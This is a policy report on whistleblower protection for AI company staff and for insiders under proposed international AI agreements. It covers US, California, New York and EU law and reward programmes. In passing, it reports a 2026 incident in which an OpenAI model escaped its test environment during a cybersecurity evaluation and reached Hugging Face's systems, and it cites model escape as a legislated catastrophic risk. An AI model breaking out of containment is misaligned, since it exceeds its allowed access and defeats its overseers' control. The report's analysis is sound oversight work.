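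Fame is another source of bias. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes famous. Journalists may also prefer stories about people of conscience. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, the true share with a financial motive could easily be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

One advantage of these cases over studies of company fraud is that 43% involved governments. Intelligence was the most common field, at 20% of cases, and three cases concerned the NSA.

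Interviews by Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello, published in 2010, support the finding on moral motives. They spoke to 26 people who had brought *qui tam* suits against drug companies. According to Beri and Baker, the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled successful claimants to a share of the money. People who have sued for a reward may prefer to talk about integrity. Even if their answers were honest, the money could still have mattered, because someone acting from conscience may be unable to afford to sue without the prospect of payment. Half of the interviewees had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

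Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. Drawing closely on the obstacles they found, they recommend a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who are threatened, anonymous reporting and enough staff to read the tips. They also want the office to advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the fines than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fines are large enough for that share to make up for a lost AI career.

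They also propose S visas for whistleblowers abroad, who could report offences such as breaches of export controls. The idea is reasonable, but their data offer little support for it, since 73% of the cases took place in the United States. Only law enforcement agencies can apply for these visas, so an AI office would need that power itself or an agency willing to apply on its behalf.

One of the 30, Christoph Meili, did get something like a family safeguard. Meili, a guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland, saved wartime records from the shredder in 1997 and received death threats. Later that year the US Congress passed a private law giving him, his wife and their two children permanent residence. Nobody had offered him this in advance, so it cannot have influenced his decision to speak out.

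### Students, fraud and weapons scientists

The personal losses in these studies are tiny compared with those of a weapons insider such as Vanunu, who spent 18 years in prison. An employee in the Santa Barbara study paid $2.50 to report, and one in the Hamburg study who lost their job gave up a wage worth about €2.70. Whistleblowers in real fraud cases lose more, but often less than people assume. *How Costly Is Whistleblowing?* estimates that American whistleblowers who had filed fraud lawsuits had annual incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower than similar colleagues, a difference of about $5,500 to $6,500. Ordinary employees bore most of this loss.

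The experiments also left out much of what makes reporting from a covert programme difficult. Employees knew for certain whether the manager had broken the law, and no prosecutor worked for the wrongdoer. Their loyalty came from a few minutes of adding numbers and guessing who had painted a picture, rather than from years of secret work with friends.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that incentives influence reporting, but not of how large a reward or how much protection a weapons scientist would need. The finding that officials may discount reports from protected whistleblowers probably applies more directly to weapons inspectorates, since they also have to decide whether to investigate uncertain claims. But inspectors would have more time and evidence than the Hamburg students.

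None of these studies tested asylum, family safeguards or immunity from prosecution for disclosing state secrets, and there seems to be no controlled study of any of them elsewhere. The studies also did not test reporting to an international inspectorate. The evidence that family safeguards work comes from cases such as Alibek's.

Researchers could run a survey experiment with former weapons scientists, since assigning real asylum at random would be unethical. Each scientist would read about the same secret programme and say whether they would report it in return for a randomly chosen offer, such as $1m, residence for one person, or residence for the whole family. The researchers could also vary whether the offer was guaranteed. The answers would only be stated intentions, but they would give the first direct comparison of how much insiders value money and their families' safety.

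## AI company staff: the OpenAI agreements and the laws that followed

Staff at AI companies who report a danger rarely face prison, but they risk losing their jobs, their shares and, if they are foreign, their right to stay in the country. Laws can prevent or repair much of this harm, so these staff should be easier to protect than those at weapons laboratories. American lawmakers began writing such laws after a dispute in 2024 over how OpenAI treated people who left.

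### Shares in exchange for silence

AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar stakes), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Bullock and Arnold explain that the agreements would have barred former employees from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

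Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He stood to lose nearly $2m, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He has said this was about 85% of his family's wealth. Anyone who refused to sign put their equity at risk, even if they had nothing to report yet, and few people will give up that much money just to keep the option of speaking later.

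After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed.

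A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed in July. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), its main allegations were that OpenAI had made staff give up any whistleblower award and get the company's consent before passing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to the agency. The complaint was clever because the agreements themselves could break that rule, so nobody had to prove that OpenAI's technology was dangerous. It was still unresolved in June 2025, and no outcome seems to have become public since.

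OpenAI's retreat left important questions open. It said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson and colleagues point out that this does not clearly rule out punishing people who make them. The statement also does not appear to cover Congress. Other companies remained free to write similar contracts. Even an unenforceable contract can keep people quiet. One AI employee said in a survey that they believed going to the government would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

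### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. California's general whistleblower law, the most important one for AI companies, protects only reports of broken laws. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where courts can protect employees dismissed for acting in the public interest, but the courts have required the employee to identify a specific law the employer broke.

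Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might conclude that this was a crime, but an employee who told the government beforehand could easily lose their job and have no legal remedy.

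Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government about that risk in advance.

Securities law can fill the gap only indirectly. The OpenAI complainants argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety promises. By that logic, Wilson and colleagues note, staff at a company that made no such promises would have nothing to report. A careless company could also protect itself by keeping its promises vague.

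The usual alternative is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger". Federal employees have had this protection for decades, and some private workers, such as railway staff who report hazardous conditions, have something similar. The standard is less precise than a list of crimes, and an employer may not know in advance which complaints it covers. But Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not protect someone who reported highly speculative fears about the future.

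### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state.

SB 53's whistleblower clauses cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, object that the law also restricts how the harm can arise. The listed causes include help with making weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control.

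Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A court can order a company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

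*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who was eligible for protection. An earlier version had covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The criticism is strongest for covert projects, because SB 53 protects the safety team, but a company could hide a project from that team, and the engineers who run the computers would probably notice it first.

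The exclusion matters less when the company has broken a law, because California's general statute protects any employee who reports the violation. SB 53 made some safety promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. An engineer could therefore report a violation of a framework under the general statute, but cannot safely report a danger that breaks no rule.

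Outside experts may be a growing gap in whistleblower protection. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These evaluators and auditors will see a great deal, but SB 53 protects a developer's employees and seems to leave out these outsiders. Ganz and Koch recommend covering them.

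Congress could also override SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since been reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear what would happen to California's whistleblower clauses. If Congress removed them without passing its own, staff would lose protection they have only just gained.

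### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would be much broader than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report any of the following, as long as they reasonably believed it was happening:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
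- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system

The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member of Congress. It does not mention the press or international inspectorates. No contract could waive these protections or force an employee into private arbitration first, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent a protected report.

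An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. The right to sue matters because the department can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that it took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing.

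Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year limit for bringing a claim, but this may help fewer people than it appears to. The bill sends complaints through the procedure for aviation workers, who have only 90 days to file, and an employee can sue only after filing. Someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer might therefore be unable to sue.

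The bill also leaves some doubt about whether back pay includes equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, is out of work for a year. Double back pay would be about $557,000 if it covered only salary, but $1.1m if it covered equity too. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably include lost equity but want the law to make this explicit. Vested equity, which is what Kokotajlo risked losing, is not back pay, so an employee would have to recover it as damages.

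Proving retaliation is often the hardest part. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her concerns played no part in the dismissal. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The bill would use SB 53's two-step test, which would help in such a dispute because the company holds most of the evidence.

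The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original by unanimous consent, but failed. Any single senator can block a bill under that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains in connection with another measure. The bill was still pending in early November.

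Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Coons and other Democratic sponsors will then be in the majority, which could improve this bill's prospects, but its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

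### Europe and New York

The European Union already had a general whistleblower directive, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives, but only from retaliation at work. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Union's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

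European law also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Its main weakness is that it generally doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The AI Act partly fixes this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. But European law would probably not help an employee in San Francisco who was dismissed after using the AI Office's channel.

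New York's labour law is closer to the federal bill. It already protects employees and individual contractors who tell their employer or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Mondaq reports that in 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a secure portal. Her request gives insiders some reason to think that someone will read their reports.

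Attorney General James may still be unable to act on the reports she receives. For now she would have to rely mainly on laws about data security and hacking. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Until then, state law may protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, but give her no power to stop the danger itself.

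| | California SB 53 | Federal bill | New York labour law | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Employees and contractors | Employees and individual contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants and others |
| What | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law, serious danger or weak security | Breach of law or serious danger to health or safety | Breach of the AI Act |
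| To whom | Employer, state attorney general, federal authorities | Employer, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Employer, public bodies | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
| Main remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay | Reinstatement and back pay | Depends on the member state |
| December 2026 | In force | Not passed | In force | In force |

### Trade secrets and security

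Companies worry that disgruntled staff could use a whistleblower law as cover for taking valuable secrets to a rival. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law drafted too broadly could allow this, but they think the federal bill avoids it by protecting only reports made inside the company or to officials. Wilson and colleagues add that an insider can often describe a danger without revealing how the company built the model. A competitor would gain much less from learning that a model helps people make a virus than from learning the method used to train it.

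Some insiders will need to reveal technical details to be believed. American trade secrets law gives them immunity if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower statutes, it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are lawful. The federal bill might not solve this, because it protects "any lawful act" of reporting and bans retaliation but doesn't grant immunity from a trade secrets lawsuit. Ganz and Koch recommend adding immunity from civil and criminal liability.

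The security argument is more serious. A foreign intelligence service would value a report describing the weak points of an AI company's defences. The federal bill protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and not all of their offices can keep such a document safe. A single secure office with technical staff would be a better recipient. However, reports can also improve security, since the bill protects staff who reveal that thieves could steal a model. Those staff would have no reason to hand over the model itself.

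Both concerns favour keeping reports away from the press, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public disclosure. Ganz and Koch, who otherwise want stronger laws, do not recommend such protection for the United States because it would be unprecedented there. Yet publicity made OpenAI change its agreements. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Several companies disclosed alarming incidents that month, so the post may not have been the cause. But insiders could reasonably conclude that going public gets the fastest response, even though it has the least legal protection.

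### An engineer finds a hidden training run

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company in California notices that thousands of the company's chips are training a model that appears in none of its plans. The safety team has not heard of the model, and the engineer does not know what it can do.

SB 53 does not require a company to announce each training run, so the secrecy may be legal. If the company's published framework promises safety checks during training, skipping them would break the law, and California's general statute would protect the engineer who reported it. Without such a promise, the engineer would be protected only for reporting a danger. SB 53's clause on catastrophic danger does not cover someone who only runs the computers. The federal bill would cover them, but a half-trained model with unknown abilities may not be a substantial or specific danger.

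Voluntary promises do not help much either. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that committed them to internal controls and independent auditors. Hiding a training run from the auditors might break the accord without breaking any law. Wilson and colleagues want legislation to protect people who report broken public commitments, which would solve this problem.

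The engineer's position is stronger in Europe because of a disclosure rule. A developer that plans to sell a model in the European Union must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. The engineer needs to know only the size of the training run and that the company has not declared it. Insiders can often establish these facts, but very few can prove that an unfinished model is dangerous. A duty to declare large training runs may therefore help whistleblowers more than a broader definition of danger would.

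If the run is part of a classified military contract, the engineer loses most of these options. The federal bill protects only lawful disclosures, so the engineer would have to take classified details to an authorised channel, such as the Defense Department's inspector general. An existing law bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report serious dangers or breaches of law to such bodies, but it excludes many intelligence agency contractors. In Europe, the AI Act does not apply to purely military systems.

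The engineer's chances would depend on whom the company was deceiving. If it was hiding the run from the military, the inspector general would have strong reason to investigate. If the military had ordered the run, the engineer would be reporting the government's own secret to one of its officials, and the government might press the company to remove the engineer. In May the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees (Congressional Record, 2026).

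A foreign engineer is unlikely to have the clearance for that contract but could easily discover the private run. The usual visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, depends on an employer. After losing the job, the engineer generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave. Under the federal bill, the engineer would have to wait at least 180 days to sue, about four months longer than the visa rules allow. The Department of Labor can order temporary reinstatement sooner, but Barnett's case shows that this remedy is unreliable. The engineer's spouse and children usually hold visas that depend on the same job, so the whole family could have to leave.

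Ganz and Koch propose letting such people stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. This is probably the cheapest family safeguard considered so far, since the family already lives in the country. The proposal could tempt someone who expects to lose their job to invent a report, much as protected employees did in the Hamburg experiment. Requiring reasonable cause should stop many false claims if officials can decide within 60 days.

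### Paying for reports of smuggled chips

None of these laws pays people for reporting. Congress has come closest to offering such payments for reports of smuggled AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in February 2026 the official in charge of enforcement told Congress that smuggling was happening. At the same hearing, a congresswoman said that only 11 officers were overseas checking how buyers used American goods, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Tips from a warehouse manager or a salesperson could help those officers find smuggled chips.

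The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* sets out the main terms. People whose original information led to a successful case would get 10% to 30% of the fines collected, paid from a fund built up from export fines. The agency would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days, deadlines that improve on the SEC's programme. Employers could not punish staff for lawful reports.

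The rewards could be large. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that the agency's penalties rose from $16m in 2024 to $324m in 2025. If every case had come from informants, their rewards would have totalled between $1.6m and $4.8m for 2024 and between $32m and $97m for 2025. The Senate sponsor's office says that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each made deals worth over $100m. The enforcement chief suggested starting penalties at four times the value of the illegal sale. A $100m sale would then bring a $400m fine and a reward of $40m to $120m.

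However, as at the SEC, the agency would have to collect the fine before it could pay the informant. An established American manufacturer can pay a fine, but a smuggler's foreign shell company may have no assets by the time investigators arrive. The informants closest to the smuggling would therefore be the least likely to receive anything, unless the fund guaranteed them a minimum payment.

Rewards for informants are better suited to chip smuggling than to most secrets in this field. Chips have serial numbers and invoices, so officials can check a tip without judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track where their chips are, which may make some informants unnecessary. But tracking does not show who is using the chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some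 Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. A data centre employee may know who the real customer is.

That employee may well live in Malaysia or Singapore, where an American ban on retaliation is hard to enforce. The published terms offer money and confidentiality, but no visa or help for relatives. They also exclude people linked to sanctions lists, which could rule out an insider at a blacklisted Chinese company, depending on how officials interpret the link.

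Informants can already seek payment through *qui tam* suits or a Justice Department pilot programme that accepts reports of export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. Neither gives informants the deadlines in the new bill.

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but the House does not seem to have voted on it by early December. In November, members of both parties tried to add several chip measures to the defence bill after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Lau and colleagues do not list the Act's reward programme among these measures.

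## Whistleblower clauses in proposed international AI agreements

Domestic AI laws mostly protect staff who report a company to their own government. They offer little protection to someone who learns that the government itself is running a secret AI project in breach of an international agreement. No such agreement exists yet, but four recent papers contain plans for one, and all four plans rely partly on insiders.

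The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, released in November 2025. It would stop countries from building AI far more capable than people until they know how to do so safely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* catalogues ways to check compliance, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at bans on research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mostly by researchers at RAND, describes six "layers" of verification, including whistleblower programmes. Aaron Scher of MIRI helped write the first three documents, so their agreement with one another is unsurprising.

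### Why research is harder to find than training

The draft agreement bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40% of their peak speed, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A serious violator would therefore need many more chips, which inspectors can look for by checking sales records, electricity use and the few factories that make them.

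Research on better algorithms leaves fewer traces. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips, half of what the draft would let anyone own unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Better algorithms could also undermine the limits on training. The draft's notes cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

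A covert research team would still eventually want more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Scher suggests that inspectors examine the code of approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, in case a team tries to use monitored chips for its larger tests. These inspections would not catch a team with its own hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

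Insiders could reveal such a team, but there may be few of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 publicly listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 94% for a team of 287 but only 5% for a team of five. According to the draft's notes, a project on a new kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", so it would have few potential whistleblowers and physical inspection would be less likely to find it.

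Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law. The people who continued would probably be unusually committed or closely watched, so a 1% chance of reporting may be too high an estimate for them.

AI could shrink these teams further by doing the research itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they could disclose it. It would probably still need people to build and maintain its data centres, too.

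### What the four papers offer

| | Draft agreement | Six-layers paper | Catalogue | Scher's 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Ban on retaliation, including prosecution; asylum | Anonymity; asylum or refugee status | Protection such as asylum | Anonymity; asylum |
| Who grants asylum | Parties to the agreement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Relatives | Covered, along with close associates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Asylum could cover family |
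| Money | Not in the article; discussed in the notes | Rewards, possibly only after confirmation | Not mentioned | Rewards modelled on the SEC's |
| Who receives reports | The coalition's technical body or a member government | Whoever verifies the agreement | Not specified | Not specified |
| How officials check them | Members' intelligence and inspections | Official declarations and other evidence | Not specified | No set procedure; the paper lists intelligence, interviews and searches |

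Article X of the draft agreement protects people who, in good faith, give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report. Including associates is useful, since the KGB questioned Alibek's former colleagues after he had got his wife and children out.

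Governments could not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison whistleblowers, cancel their visas or restrict their movements because of a report. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void. Parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue travel documents guaranteeing safe passage, and arrange secure transit. As written, this would protect families more strongly than the safeguard Clark and Sohn proposed. According to the proposal, the Refugee Convention might need an amendment to make reporting a secret AI project a recognised ground for asylum.

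The article does not specify whether a government may prosecute whistleblowers for their own part in banned research. This matters because participants often know the most. The draft also requires members to change their laws where necessary to punish banned research, but it includes no similar requirement for secrecy laws. The ban on prosecuting whistleblowers implies that members would have to change those too, but a local judge might want an explicit provision.

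The drafters are undecided about paying whistleblowers. In their notes on Article X, they suggest that states could do so, but warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". In their notes on another article, they mention financial incentives as though Article X already offered them. The objection matters because the agreement would need the support of the United States and China, and each would see its own citizens as the ones being paid to defect.

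Payment from an international fund would look less like a bribe than payment from a rival government. But under the draft, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, and both would have to agree on it. Each would therefore help pay rewards to people who exposed its own secret projects, and could block the money.

Scher offers the SEC's whistleblower programme as a direct model for rewards, but the SEC pays insiders a share of the fines it collects, and a secret state project would produce no fine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when investigators can independently confirm a claim. This should deter many liars, but an honest insider would get nothing if the accused government kept the investigators out.

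### How a report would travel

The catalogue does not describe how a secure channel would work, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular private meetings between verifiers and many of the relevant staff. Because attendance would be routine, it would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

These meetings could also uncover violations that staff have seen without realising it. Verifiers could ask staff whether their employer's official declarations match the work they did. A researcher might know nothing about a secret project but notice that a declared experiment never took place. To protect trade secrets, governments would agree in advance on what staff may discuss, and staff could not simply hand over models, data or code.

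The plan depends on the inspected government letting its staff attend. It would also be cumbersome at the largest companies, some of which have around 100,000 employees. The paper rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, partly because a government might tell each person too little for them to reveal the project.

Under the draft agreement, an insider could report to a member government or to the coalition's technical body, which would offer confidential channels with the option of anonymity. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities. But another clause of the same article requires it to give the United States and China all the compliance information it receives, unfiltered. If someone reported a secret American project to the technical body, the US government would therefore receive that information too.

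The technical body could perhaps remove the whistleblower's name and still comply, but that would not help much if only a dozen people knew the facts in the report. The drafters could fix this by withholding whistleblower reports from the accused government, but only the rival power would then receive them, which would make reporting look more like espionage.

If a report seems credible, a member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site:

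1. The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
2. The host government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving.
3. Both the inspected government and the one that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors.

China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Even elsewhere, 24 hours is plenty of time for a small research team to delete its code, though not to move a large data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever used the procedure.

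A blocked inspection could be dangerous because the draft also lets a member act alone on "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the member could launch military strikes, which the Executive Council would review. An insider's report could therefore contribute to a decision to bomb a laboratory. After Curveball, governments should want much more than one person's account before doing that. Some honest insiders may also stay silent because they fear for their colleagues' lives.

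### A researcher whose parents cannot leave

Suppose a closed state has joined the agreement. An AI researcher there is asked by a former colleague for help with a training method, and she realises that he belongs to a secret government team doing banned research. Only about ten people know about it. Her parents need official permission to go abroad and are unlikely to get it.

The draft agreement would protect a whistleblower who reported credible information in good faith, but it does not specify who decides whether a report meets those conditions. The whistleblower would not have to show that a violation had been carried out, because attempted and planned violations also count.

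An insider would be reckless to report through her own state's channel, since the government she is accusing might run it. The technical body is safer, as long as it does not pass on details that identify her. If her state is China, the draft's information-sharing clause makes that hard to guarantee. She could also tell another member government. The draft explicitly protects such a disclosure, whereas German law can treat it as treason even when the secret is illegal. But she would still have to get a message to that government without her own government finding out.

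The whistleblower could then ask for asylum. The draft expects members to offer it but does not oblige any particular country to take her. It also does not explain how someone still in her home country would apply. Norway turned Vanunu away because he applied while still in Israel. Her travel papers would also be useful only if her own government's border guards accepted them.

The government is also forbidden to threaten her parents or restrict their movements because of her report. But they already needed permission to travel before she reported anything, so officials could claim that a refusal had nothing to do with her report. An application to travel from the whole family could also alert the police before she had told anyone.

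Suppose that being identified would cost an insider $3m in prison time and lost career, and that she values the likely harm to her parents at $2m. If she leaves the country, her own loss falls to $1m, but the government can infer from her departure that she reported.

| What she does | Chance of identification | Loss if identified | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and stays | 30% | $5m | $1.5m |
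| Reports and leaves alone | 100% | $3m | $3m |
| Reports and leaves with her parents | 100% | $1m | $1m |
| Reports through a safer channel and stays | 10% | $5m | $0.5m |

Granting asylum to the whistleblower alone would double her expected loss. Because her parents cannot leave, the agreement can help her most by giving her a safer way to report.

If the government identifies her anyway and arrests her father, it commits a separate violation of the agreement. The Executive Council could respond by demanding extra monitoring, making the government give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But only member governments can file a formal complaint, whereas the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would let informants appeal directly to the inspectorate. The Council also decides by consensus, so any state with a seat could block a finding against itself. The family safeguard would therefore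 be easier to enforce against a small state than against China or the United States.

### Travel limits and rewards for reporting leakers

Some governments already restrict travel in ways that would make such a clause difficult to use. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that Chinese officials had begun requiring leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Nuclear scientists and executives at state companies had faced similar limits for years. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer.

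The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September some AI and chip executives' close relatives, such as spouses and children, also needed approval even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the ministry they asked for comment did not reply. On 15 September China also began enforcing published rules that allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

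The travel restrictions are reportedly meant to keep technology and talent in China, and there is no sign that officials were thinking of whistleblowers. But insiders who cannot travel cannot easily report from abroad, and those who can travel but must leave their children in China have a strong reason to return. The Soviet Union kept weapons scientists' families at home for the same reason.

China also pays people to report leakers. In 2017 Beijing's security authorities offered 10,000 to 500,000 yuan (then about $1,500 to $73,000) for information about spies. In June 2022 the Ministry of State Security introduced national rewards for reporting threats to national security, paying 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable information. Chinese law also lets people who help with counter-espionage ask for protection for themselves and their close relatives.

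These rewards are small by the SEC's standards, but a colleague who denounces the researcher to the police risks almost nothing, so even a modest payment can exceed the expected loss. The researcher risks prison for a reward that the draft does not promise. The rewards for denouncing her may also stop her from asking a trusted colleague whether what she saw was a violation.

Prosecutors could also use secrecy law. China's criminal code punishes people who give state secrets to organisations outside the country, which would presumably include an inspectorate. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death in the gravest cases. The draft would forbid prosecuting a whistleblower for making a report, but a government that wanted to punish her could charge her with something else, such as tax fraud.

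### How an agreement could answer

Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and tell staff to report it. CIA director James Schlesinger set a good precedent in 1973 when he ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled nearly 700 pages. But Schlesinger was new to the job and wanted to know what his predecessors had done, whereas a leader who had ordered a secret project could make the declaration insincerely. Even an insincere declaration might help, because every insider could quote it in their own defence and foreign governments could check that staff had received it.

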